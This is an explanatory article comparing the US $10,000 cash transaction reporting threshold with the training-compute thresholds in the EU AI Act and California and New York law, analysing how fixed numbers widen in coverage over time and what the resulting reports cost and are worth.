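# Fixed reporting thresholds that widen in coverage: the $10,000 cash report and training-compute limits for AI

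## What is a reporting threshold, and how can its coverage change without an amendment?

A reporting threshold is a number above which a person or firm must report to an authority or meet some other duty. In the United States, a bank must report a cash deposit of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. In the European Union, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations must notify the European Commission. Both numbers are static thresholds, which stay the same until someone amends them. As prices rise, computers improve and budgets grow, the same number can cover far more deposits or models than it did when lawmakers chose it.

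The cash rule falls under the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 US law that requires financial institutions to keep records and report to the Treasury. *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), covers each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or transfer in currency "of more than $10,000", so a deposit of exactly $10,000 is not covered. The eCFR's *Filing of reports* gives the bank 15 days to send a currency transaction report (CTR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act. The Treasury chose the $10,000 figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

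The AI rule uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers). This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and operations per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at that speed for a week to reach 10^25 operations, and more in practice, because chips run below their rated speed in real training runs.

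10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten million billion billion. The other common figure, 10^26, is ten times as large and appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an optimistic 2024 rental price, the computing would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger of this sort. *Article 51* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", and so treats it as a model with systemic risk. Under *Article 52* in the same text, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will.

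### Why lawmakers choose bright lines

Lawmakers could have told banks to report "large" deposits and developers to report "dangerous" models instead of setting a number. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver illustrates this choice with an American rule that required airline pilots to retire at 60. He compares it with a rule barring any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, and with one disqualifying pilots using tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. He judges all three on transparency (whether the words have one accepted meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (whether the results match what the rule-maker wanted).

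The birthday rule is the most transparent of the three. It is also easy to enforce, since a date of birth is hard to dispute. But it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should not. The "unreasonable risk" version matches the aim on paper, but every reader interprets it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are a nuisance to use. Diver sees no fourth version that avoids this trade-off.

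Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, adds that a precise rule typically costs more to create, while a vague standard costs more each time someone has to interpret it. Precision should therefore pay best where the same question comes up over and over. That describes the cash rule well. Banks file CTRs by the million, and a teller can apply the rule by reading a number. (US law has a vaguer duty for the same counters. A bank files a suspicious activity report, or SAR, because a transaction looks suspicious, rather than only because it is large, and somebody has to make that judgement each time.)

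Volume is a much weaker justification for the compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite an estimate of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and a regulator could consider that many one by one. A better justification is that developers can estimate compute before training. The EU's *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contrasts this with test results, which are available only once the model exists, and effects on the public, which are known only after release. Developers need to know early whether they are covered so that they can meet duties that apply during training, such as guarding the model against theft.

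Bright lines are also hard to dispute, though less so than they look. Some of the banks and other filers that GAO interviewed were unsure which of a day's transactions to add together. For AI, the EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two ways of estimating the total, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, and call for standard methods. Regulators also have no independent technical means of checking the totals that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about the exact method of measurement, because compute grows so fast that small discrepancies soon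 stop mattering. That is a fair argument for the largest models, but small discrepancies could still matter to a developer whose run lands at 9 × 10^24.

### The number is a proxy

Congress used the amount of cash as a proxy for crime, and European legislators used the amount of training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability. Crime and dangerous capability are much harder to measure. *The California Report* names two weaknesses that follow: most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point, and a threshold necessarily favours what people can measure over what they are worried about.

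The cash threshold leads to errors in both directions. A restaurant owner who deposits more than $10,000 in honest weekend takings triggers a report, while a drug dealer who deposits $9,000 does not. Splitting deposits to stay below the threshold, called structuring, takes so little effort that Congress made it a crime. A compute threshold is harder for a developer to avoid. Heim and Koessler point out that, with the same algorithms, using less compute generally produces a less capable model, which is also likely to be less risky.

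Compute has a different weakness as a proxy, because several steps separate it from risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, which tends to increase its capability, which in turn tends to increase risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend the threshold as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, with safety measures chosen on the basis of later tests. EU lawmakers took a similar view in *Recital 111* in the European Commission's text, describing training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change over time. The Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate models below it. The cash rule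 also has exceptions, including one for buying stamps at the post office.

These remedies address a proxy that is inaccurate when lawmakers adopt it. A proxy can also start out accurate and become less so over time. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

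### How a fixed number comes to cover more

Coverage means how many transactions, models or firms lie above a threshold at a given time. It is the number of cases, N(t), multiplied by the share of them above the threshold T. Now suppose that every case grows by the same factor s(t) after the starting date, so that s = 2 means everything has doubled. A case that began at size x has reached size x · s(t), and it exceeds T exactly when x exceeds T / s(t). So:

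Coverage(t) = N(t) × S₀(T / s(t))

Here S₀(x) is the share of cases that were larger than x at the start. In the original units, the fixed threshold T has become T / s(t). If prices and deposits both double, the $10,000 rule covers the same share of deposits that a $5,000 rule would have covered on the first day.

The speed of this decline has a convenient measure. If s(t) grows at a steady logarithmic rate g, meaning that s(t) = e^(gt), the real value of the threshold has a half-life of:

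h = ln 2 / g

The logarithmic rate, g, is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With inflation of 4% a year, g is ln 1.04, or about 0.039, and the half-life is nearly 18 years. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, g is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the half-life is six months. The logarithm matters when growth is this fast, because using the plain growth rate of 300% would give a half-life of less than three months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a similar pace for the largest systems, whose training compute grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Relative to those systems, a threshold fixed at the start of that period would have fallen to one 350-millionth of its original level by the end.

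A half-life describes the threshold, but the number of cases above it can change quite differently. Suppose ten invented cases have sizes 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 30, and the threshold is 10. The sizes could be deposits in thousands of dollars, or amounts of training compute in units of 10^24 FLOP. Two cases exceed the threshold. All ten then double in size several times.

| Doublings so far | Threshold in original units | Cases above it |
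|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 7 |

After four doublings every case is 16 times as large, and the count has risen three and a half times. Each doubling adds the cases that were between half the threshold and the threshold. The count doubles with every doubling in size only if the share of cases above size x falls in proportion to 1/x. If the share falls in proportion to 1/x², so that very large cases are rarer, each doubling in size quadruples the count. Growth in the number of cases, N, raises the count further. If the ten cases had become twenty during the first doubling, with the same spread of sizes, the count would have gone from two to six.

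Kumar and Manning's forecast shows the same gap between size and count. They assume that the total compute available for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, yet their median count of models above 10^25 less than doubles each year from 2025 to 2028. Their count includes every model released so far, so it can never fall, whereas CTR totals start again from zero each year. Comparisons of their growth should allow for this difference. The formula is also a simplification, since cases do not all grow at the same rate. The largest training runs may grow faster than the rest, and customers who switch from cash to cards reduce N even while prices rise.

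### Three causes of wider coverage

The simplest cause of wider coverage is that the unit loses value. With inflation, the same used car or week's takings comes to more dollars, eventually more than $10,000, although nothing else about the transaction has changed. A FLOP cannot lose value in this way, and if anything it gains value as algorithmic efficiency improves and developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. A model trained with 10^25 operations today is likely to be more capable than one trained with 10^25 operations some years ago.

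A second possibility is that the activity gets cheaper. Price-performance, the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys, has doubled about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite. Cheaper hardware brings smaller developers under the rule by letting them afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, though Heim and Koessler stress that it does not change what such a model can do.

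People may also spend more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that training costs rose dramatically even as compute became cheaper, because developers increased their use of it faster than the price fell. On the figures above, price-performance that doubles every 2.1 years accounts for growth of roughly 1.4 times a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the remaining factor of nearly 3 comes from bigger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips. Kumar and Manning cite a similar breakdown for total AI compute worldwide: each year the number of chips grows 1.35 times, their efficiency 1.65 times, and the share of them used for AI 1.5 times. Adjusting a threshold by a consumer price index would correct for inflation but not for any of these changes.

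Whether wider coverage is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. If 10^25 operations marks a level of compute at which any model deserves scrutiny, lawmakers intended the threshold to cover more models as more reach that level. Wider coverage may also do no harm if the extra reports take little effort to file and are easy to ignore. But if the threshold is meant to pick out the few most advanced models of the day, it no longer does so once many models exceed it.

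## How did the $10,000 cash threshold come to cover more transactions, and what are the extra reports worth?

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation in April 1972, though people often date it to 1970, the year of the Bank Secrecy Act. In the Act, Congress asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators but specified no figure and left the details to the Treasury. When GAO asked FinCEN why the Treasury had picked $10,000, officials could produce no record of the reasoning and did not know whether anyone had done a formal analysis.

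They suggested that the number may come from an older rule. In 1945 the Treasury used the Trading with the Enemy Act to make financial institutions file monthly reports of cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury's notice did not explain the figure either. The 1945 rule was less strict in one way, because banks could leave out transactions they judged to be in line with legitimate and customary business.

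Because the threshold has no recorded purpose, nobody can say how many transactions the Treasury meant it to cover in 1972. Critics who call today's coverage too wide therefore need another standard. The best one available is whether the reports are highly useful, the test Congress wrote into the Act.

### How far inflation lowered the threshold

GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 had the buying power of about $72,880 in 2023, which implies average inflation of about 4% a year. The $10,000 threshold in 2023 was therefore worth about $1,370 in 1972 money.

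Financial institutions filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal year 2023, a rise of 62%. They filed an average of about 15.4 million a year from 2014 to 2018, the same as in 2014, so nearly all the growth since 2014 came after 2018.

GAO also estimated that if the threshold had followed consumer prices since 1972, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year from 2014 on. A $20,000 threshold, still far below the inflation-adjusted level, would have cut 2023 filings by 65%. These estimates assume that customers would have handled their cash the same way under a different threshold, which is not quite right, since some people keep their deposits below $10,000 on purpose.

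The 90% figure means that at least nine in ten of today's reports cover sums that, adjusted for inflation, would have been too small to report in 1972. It does not mean that inflation has multiplied the number of reports by ten, because people's use of cash has also changed since then.

### Inflation alone should have more than doubled the reports

Consumer prices rose by about 69% between 2002 and 2023, and filings rose by 62%. Reports rise in step with prices only for one particular spread of transaction sizes, so the similar percentages don't show that inflation explains almost all of the increase. GAO did not estimate that spread, but its figures allow a rough calculation.

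Suppose that the share of cash transactions larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. This pattern is called a power law, and the exponent α measures how quickly large transactions become rare. Doubling the threshold then leaves 2^(−α) of the reports. Since a threshold of $20,000 would have left 35% of them in 2023:

2^(−α) = 0.35, so α = ln(1/0.35) / ln 2 ≈ 1.5

An exponent calculated from one pair of thresholds might not hold at others. GAO sorted reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023 by dollar value, so the exponent can be checked at other thresholds.

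| Threshold | Reports above it (millions) | Share of all reports | Share expected if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 167.5 | 100% | 100% |
| $20,000 | 60.5 | 36% | 35% |
| $30,000 | 35.1 | 21% | 19% |
| $50,000 | 18.4 | 11% | 9% |
| $72,880 | 12.0 | 7% | 5% |

The power law fits well up to $20,000 but underestimates the number of very large transactions. This error is acceptable here because 21 years of inflation mostly affect transactions fairly close to the threshold.

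When all prices grow by a factor s, a fixed threshold covers s^α times as many transactions. Prices grew by a factor of 1.69 from 2002 to 2023, so with α = 1.5, coverage should have grown by a factor of 1.69^1.5, or about 2.2. Inflation alone should therefore have raised filings from 12.9 million to roughly 28 million, but the actual figure was 20.9 million.

A different exponent would not close the gap. For 69% inflation to produce 62% more reports, the exponent α would have to be about 0.9, but it is above 1.1 even among the largest transactions that can be checked, those between $50,000 and $72,880. The calculation also leaves out growth in the population and the economy, which should have produced still more reports.

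Adjusted for inflation, $10,000 in 2002 was equivalent to $16,900 in 2023. About 9.5 million of the reports in 2023 would have been above $16,900, compared with 12.9 million reports in 2002. So in inflation-adjusted terms, large cash transactions became about a quarter less common while the number of reports rose by 62%.

Most of that decline came before 2014. From 2002 to 2014, inflation should have raised filings by about 52%, but they rose by 19%. From 2014 to 2023, it should have raised them by about 45%, and they rose by 36%. Extrapolating from the slow growth before 2014 will probably underestimate how fast the threshold's coverage widens now.

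### Less cash, more exemptions, better software

The move from cash to cards is the most obvious possible explanation for the missing reports. GAO suggests that a further shift to credit cards during the COVID-19 pandemic may have reduced filings in 2020, but it does not estimate how card use affected filings over the whole period.

Exemptions also removed some reports. In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to reduce the number of CTRs by exempting some customers, and the Treasury issued rules in 1997 and 1998. Banks may now skip reports on other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the major stock exchanges and certain other businesses. FinCEN loosened the conditions in a rule that took effect in January 2009. A later FinCEN study found that the change may have lowered filings that year.

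Exemptions could have removed many more reports. About 60% of CTRs involve a business, but the simplest business exemption covers only listed companies and some of their subsidiaries. There were about 6,000 listed companies, while the CTRs of fiscal 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. Other businesses can qualify unless they earn more than half their revenue from certain activities, including gambling, money transmission and car sales. A bank has to calculate that share and review it every year. Representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that exempting a customer generally took more time and money, and carried more legal risk, than filing the reports.

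Software increased the number of reports. Vendors told GAO that automated systems are better than tellers at spotting several transactions that add up to more than $10,000. Some of the extra reports therefore come from catching transactions that the rule already covered but tellers used to miss, not from inflation or a change in the law.

### Expansions that somebody decided on

Lawmakers and officials have also widened the rule on purpose. In 1987 the Treasury set out to catch people who split up their deposits. It required institutions to add up all the cash they knew was brought in by or for one person during a business day. If a shop sends three employees to three branches with $4,000 each, and the bank knows that they all act for the shop, it must report the total of $12,000.

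New laws and regulations also required more kinds of institutions to file. In fiscal 2023, casinos filed about 10% of CTRs, and money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, filed about 4%. New filers cannot explain the whole increase, because banks and credit unions alone filed about 17.6 million reports that year, or about 84% of the total, which is more than the 12.9 million that all institutions filed in 2002.

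FinCEN also began to ask for more information in each report. It redesigned the form for electronic filing, which became mandatory in 2013, and added fields for gender and industry code. The form now has 57 fields. The new fields are officially optional, but FinCEN expects institutions to complete them if they know the answer. The customer's gender appears on 77% of forms, but about 60% of the law enforcement agencies that GAO surveyed rarely or never use that information.

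Until the 1990s, banks reported suspicious customers partly by ticking a box on the CTR itself. In 1992 Congress authorised separate suspicious activity reports, which gave investigators a more direct way to learn about suspicious cash. The Treasury then had a good opportunity to narrow the CTR rules, but it made only minimal cuts.

Unlike these changes, inflation has no specific date or responsible agency, but it has probably added more reports since 2002 than any of them.

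### How many reports does anyone open?

To find out whether the reports are useful, GAO obtained FinCEN's records of all 167.5 million CTRs from fiscal 2014 to 2023 and logs of who opened them. Most agencies search the reports through a FinCEN website, the BSA Portal. Some large federal agencies also copy the reports into their own systems, and GAO collected data from five of these. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 197 (60%) replied.

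Over the ten years, law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of the reports through the portal, two thirds of them only once. The share is not much higher when agencies have more time. They had opened 6.6% of reports within five years of filing, and 7.6% of the 2014 reports after nine years.

Agencies also use the reports a good deal through their own systems, but those systems' logs are incomplete, so GAO could combine the data only for fiscal 2023. In that year, agencies opened between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the reports filed since 2014, or less than 3%. This figure covers one year of use across nearly every system, while the 5.4% covers ten years of use through the portal alone, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agencies use the reports less than the portal data suggest.

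The share of reports that agencies opened in any system over the whole ten years is unknown, but a generous guess is a quarter. That assumes they opened 4.2 million reports every year, as in 2023, and never opened the same report in two different years, which would make 42 million in ten years. The true share is probably well below a quarter, since people tend to go back to the same reports and portal use in 2023 was the highest in five years.

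In 2023, agencies opened 3.4% of the reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below it. The type of institution filing the report made a bigger difference than the amount. Agencies opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, compared with less than 3% of those from banks and credit unions.

### Opening a report is not the same as using it

Some log entries overstate how much the reports are used. An investigator can download 5,000 reports from the portal at once without reading any of them. IRS Criminal Investigation had by far the most activity on an internal system, with 3.6 million entries in 2023, but its system records an entry whenever someone loads a page that draws on a CTR, even if that person doesn't look at the CTR information.

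Other uses go uncounted. The portal's search results display some of the information in a report, and the system makes no record unless the user opens the full document. Officials at two agencies that use CTRs heavily told GAO that investigators would normally open a relevant report rather than rely on the search results, so this uncounted use may not be large. An investigator may download a report once and consult it many times or pass it to colleagues. GAO also left out intelligence agencies and FinCEN's own analysts.

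A more basic problem with judging the reports by the share that agencies open is that investigators mostly use CTRs as a database, which they search by a suspect's name or date of birth. Nobody can know in advance which names will matter, so a useful database will always contain many reports that nobody opens. A better measure of a particular group of reports is how much investigators would lose without it, which access logs show only indirectly.

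The best evidence of what CTRs are worth would be their results, but only about 13% of agencies record anything about their use of CTRs. IRS Criminal Investigation does, and its data show about 35 new cases a year attributed to CTRs between 2020 and 2022. Institutions were filing around 18 million reports a year, or about half a million for each new case. This ratio understates the value of CTRs because it covers only one agency and leaves out their main use, which is helping existing investigations.

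### Law enforcement wants to keep the threshold

In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies had used CTRs in the previous three years, and 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions. Investigators used them to find unknown bank accounts, spot businesses that under-reported their revenue, and identify the person who carried the cash into the bank. An estimated 76% expected a higher threshold to harm their work, and 52% thought a lower one would help.

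There are two reasons to discount these answers somewhat. First, an agency counts as a user even if only a few of its staff use CTRs. When GAO surveyed individual investigators and other staff at six federal agencies for a 2020 study, 67% had used CTRs at least occasionally. Second, banks pay for the reports, so the agencies are unlikely to ask for fewer.

About 90% of agencies in the survey said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of CTRs, and 64% said these would have worked about as efficiently. Yet 75% expected harm if the government abolished CTRs and relied on suspicious activity reports alone. These answers are consistent if agencies value CTRs for recording large transactions that nobody at the bank found suspicious.

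IRS Criminal Investigation disagreed that FinCEN could raise the threshold without making the reports less useful. It told GAO that a higher threshold would seriously damage its work. Homeland Security Investigations said a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold.

### The case for small sums, and the $250 proposal

If small transactions matter to investigators, wider coverage might be an accidental benefit of inflation. The US government made its most detailed case for watching small sums in a proposal about a different threshold. Since 1995, financial institutions have had to keep records of money transfers of $3,000 or more and pass the customer's details to the next institution in the chain. They do not routinely send these records to the Treasury. In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for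 transfers that begin or end outside the United States.

The Federal Register notice *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information on Funds Transfers* (2020) describes an analysis of about 2,000 suspicious activity reports with a possible link to terrorist financing. The reports, which money transmitters filed between 2016 and 2019, covered 1.29 million transfers. Nearly all the transfers were international, and the median was about $255. In 363 reports with a possible link to fentanyl trafficking, the median transfer was about $283. In criminal cases the notice mentions, one man wired $250 to a foreign terrorist organisation, and another received about $8,700 from people connected to such an organisation, mostly in amounts below $3,000.

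This is good evidence that small transfers can finance serious crimes, but weaker evidence for a lower threshold, because money transmitters had already noticed and reported these transfers under the existing rules. The agencies replied that some institutions miss suspicious activity, and that a pattern may appear only after someone combines the records. That is plausible, but the 2,000 reports cannot show how often it happens. FinCEN also chose the reports with search terms, and each covers about 645 transfers on average, so many of the transfers may have been innocent.

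The notice gives no typical size for ordinary international transfers either. If most people who send money to their families also send around $255, we can learn little about terrorists from the median. In 2006, the Justice Department's money laundering section supported a lower threshold, although it warned that criminals would split their transfers to stay below it and that investigators would struggle to tell the smaller transfers from legitimate ones.

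Costs were also in dispute. The agencies thought the effect on institutions was likely to be low. *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that they estimated 3.3 million extra hours of work a year, worth at least $80 million. That would be more than the $54.7 million FinCEN estimated as the yearly cost of all CTRs.

The agencies withdrew the proposal effective 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), and the threshold remains at $3,000. They had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them near-identical form letters. Some commenters feared that the rule would make it harder to send money home and push people towards services with less oversight. Others wanted a higher threshold because of inflation since 1995. The agencies attributed the withdrawal to the time that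 had passed and to changes in cryptocurrency markets and law, so their decision does not settle whether records of small transfers are worth having.

None of this does much to justify a $10,000 cash threshold. A $255 transfer is far below it and will remain so under any foreseeable inflation. Catching transfers this small would require a much lower threshold or better reports of suspicious activity.

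### What the reports cost

FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file. GAO used FinCEN's estimate of total costs to calculate an average of about $3.40 per report. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed found FinCEN's estimates reasonable. Others put the cost at $10 to $81 per report, because staff have to track down missing details and managers check the form before filing. One bank's representative said the branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes.

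The 20.9 million reports filed in 2023 cost about $71 million at FinCEN's figure of $3.40 each, or about $209 million at $10 each. They would cost $1.7 billion at $81 each, but that was the highest estimate from a small group of institutions and is unlikely to be a good average. Agencies opened only 5.4% of reports through the portal, so the cost per opened report is about $60 on FinCEN's figure, or about $185 at $10 each. Either amount is cheap if the report helps to solve a crime. Most opened reports presumably do not, but nobody has measured how many do.

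The rule also creates work for transactions that never lead to a report. Because a bank must add up the day's transactions, it may not know until the afternoon that a morning deposit is part of a reportable total. One large bank therefore collects details from anyone who deposits $500 or more. Three other large banks read the same rules differently and collect no details below $10,000.

### Structuring

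A fixed threshold also leads to suspicious activity reports, because banks must report customers who seem to be structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid a CTR). In fiscal 2023, institutions filed more than 575,000 reports of attempts to avoid the threshold. Each of these reports takes more effort than a CTR because someone has to describe the suspicious behaviour in writing.

Criminals know about CTRs, and their attempts to avoid them create patterns that banks can detect, which many investigators consider one of the main benefits of the threshold. Inflation has made avoidance harder. A drug dealer with $100,000 in cash needs at least ten deposits to stay within the $10,000 limit, but would need only two if the threshold were $72,880. Agencies opened structuring reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

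Inflation has also put more honest people at risk of breaking the law against structuring. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers who dislike giving their details cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. Someone who splits up $12,000 from the sale of a car for that reason may be committing a federal crime, even if the money is clean. That $12,000 is worth about $1,650 in 1972 dollars, far below the original $10,000 threshold.

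### Privacy

A CTR gives the government a person's name, address and taxpayer number, and usually their occupation and phone number, even if no one suspects them of wrongdoing. Most of the think tanks and privacy groups that GAO interviewed supported a higher threshold. Two of their representatives warned that reports on legitimate transactions could build up into a vast surveillance database. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, similarly objected that the $250 proposal would bring ordinary people's everyday payments under surveillance and that the agencies had not seriously weighed the loss of privacy, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026).

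Each report adds to the privacy risk, even if no one opens it. Since June 2024 the portal has offered only reports from the current year and the ten before it, but the FBI, customs officers and immigration investigators keep their own copies indefinitely. In August 2024 the Treasury's inspector general also found weaknesses in how FinCEN managed outside agencies' access to the data.

Some people may avoid banks altogether. In a 2021 government survey, privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account. This does not show that CTRs are the cause, and most people without an account probably never handle $10,000 in cash. But a fixed cash threshold matters most for the groups that rely most on cash, including undocumented and low-income people.

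### Would a higher threshold remove the right reports?

GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of reports without making them less valuable to law enforcement, for example by raising the threshold or allowing more exemptions. FinCEN agreed to look for ways to cut the reports that nobody uses. GAO's data give some reason to doubt that raising the threshold is the best way to reduce the number of reports.

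A threshold of $20,000 would have removed 64% of the reports of the past decade and 59% of those that agencies opened through the portal. A threshold of $72,880 would have removed 93% and 89%. The amount of cash is a poor guide to whether an investigator will want the report, so a higher threshold removes nearly the same share of the reports that agencies open as of those they ignore. In the survey, 72% of agencies also saw no difference in usefulness between reports above and below $50,000.

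A higher threshold could still be a good idea. Investigators might find the same information elsewhere, and the money saved and privacy gained could be worth the loss. But useful reports would be lost, and the low rate of access does not show otherwise.

Exempting routine cash businesses looks like a slightly more precise way to cut unused reports than raising the threshold. Through the portal, agencies had opened about 5.0 of every 100 reports that a $20,000 threshold would have removed, compared with about 3.9 of every 100 reports on food shops, restaurants and bars, and petrol stations. The difference is modest, and the figures are rough because most CTRs give no industry code. IRS Criminal Investigation, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations all support exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk, although IRS Criminal Investigation opposes a higher threshold.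 A busy restaurant can also be a good place to launder money, so such an exemption would depend on banks knowing which customers are low-risk.

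## Which AI rules use 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and who can change the numbers?

The Treasury can change the $10,000 cash threshold by regulation, without a vote in Congress. As of December 2026, three laws set a compute threshold: the EU's AI Act at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act at 10^26. The European Commission can change the EU figure itself. In California the legislature would have to pass another law, and the same is probably true in New York. Two federal rules in the United States also used 10^26, but neither was in effect by the end of 2025.

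### What a model above 10^25 means for its developer in the EU

The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The AI Act defines these loosely, as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test that is easier for developers to check. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) on a large amount of data.

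A model can pass this test and still fall outside the definition, as in one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. By the same reasoning, a model that only forecasts the weather would not come under the systemic-risk rules even at 10^26 operations.

Developers of all general-purpose models have some basic duties. They must document the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer takes on four more duties, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the official text:

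- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can normally skip some of the documentation, but they lose that exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply with these rules by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up. The Act also provides for formal technical standards, but the Commission had not asked for any on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updates.

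### Which operations count

Under Recital 111 in the European Commission's text, the total includes all computation that goes into improving a model's capabilities before deployment, so running the finished model for customers does not count. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the main training run, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data and 10^24 on fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. That is just above the 10^25 threshold, though the main run alone is below it.

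The Commission's guidelines accept estimates based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. The second method works because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

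What counts as an operation is also somewhat unclear. The Act's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". California counts integer operations as well. On a literal reading, a developer would have to count training done in integer arithmetic under California's law but not under the EU's. SB 53 also differs on which stages to include. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

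A change in the counting method can move a model across the threshold without any change to the number. The Commission has some power over the method. It can adopt binding rules on how developers measure and calculate what they put in their documentation, and it can revise its guidelines at any time. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

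Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for an original model of 10^25, and ten times as much for one of 10^26. The modification threshold therefore rises with the compute used for the original, unlike the fixed 10^25 threshold. A company that cannot be expected to know the original figure can use fallback thresholds instead.

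Under the guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant derived from a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), so a developer can't escape the basic duties by shrinking the model.

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before a model crosses the threshold, as soon as it is known that the model will cross it. When the deadline starts is open to argument, since a company may plan a run of 10^25 operations and then cancel it. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for pre-training, and ask for more clarity on how certain a developer has to be that the model will cross the threshold.

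### Arguing that a model is harmless

Under Article 52 in the European Commission's text, a developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to supply the evidence. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. Under the guidelines, developers should base their case on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

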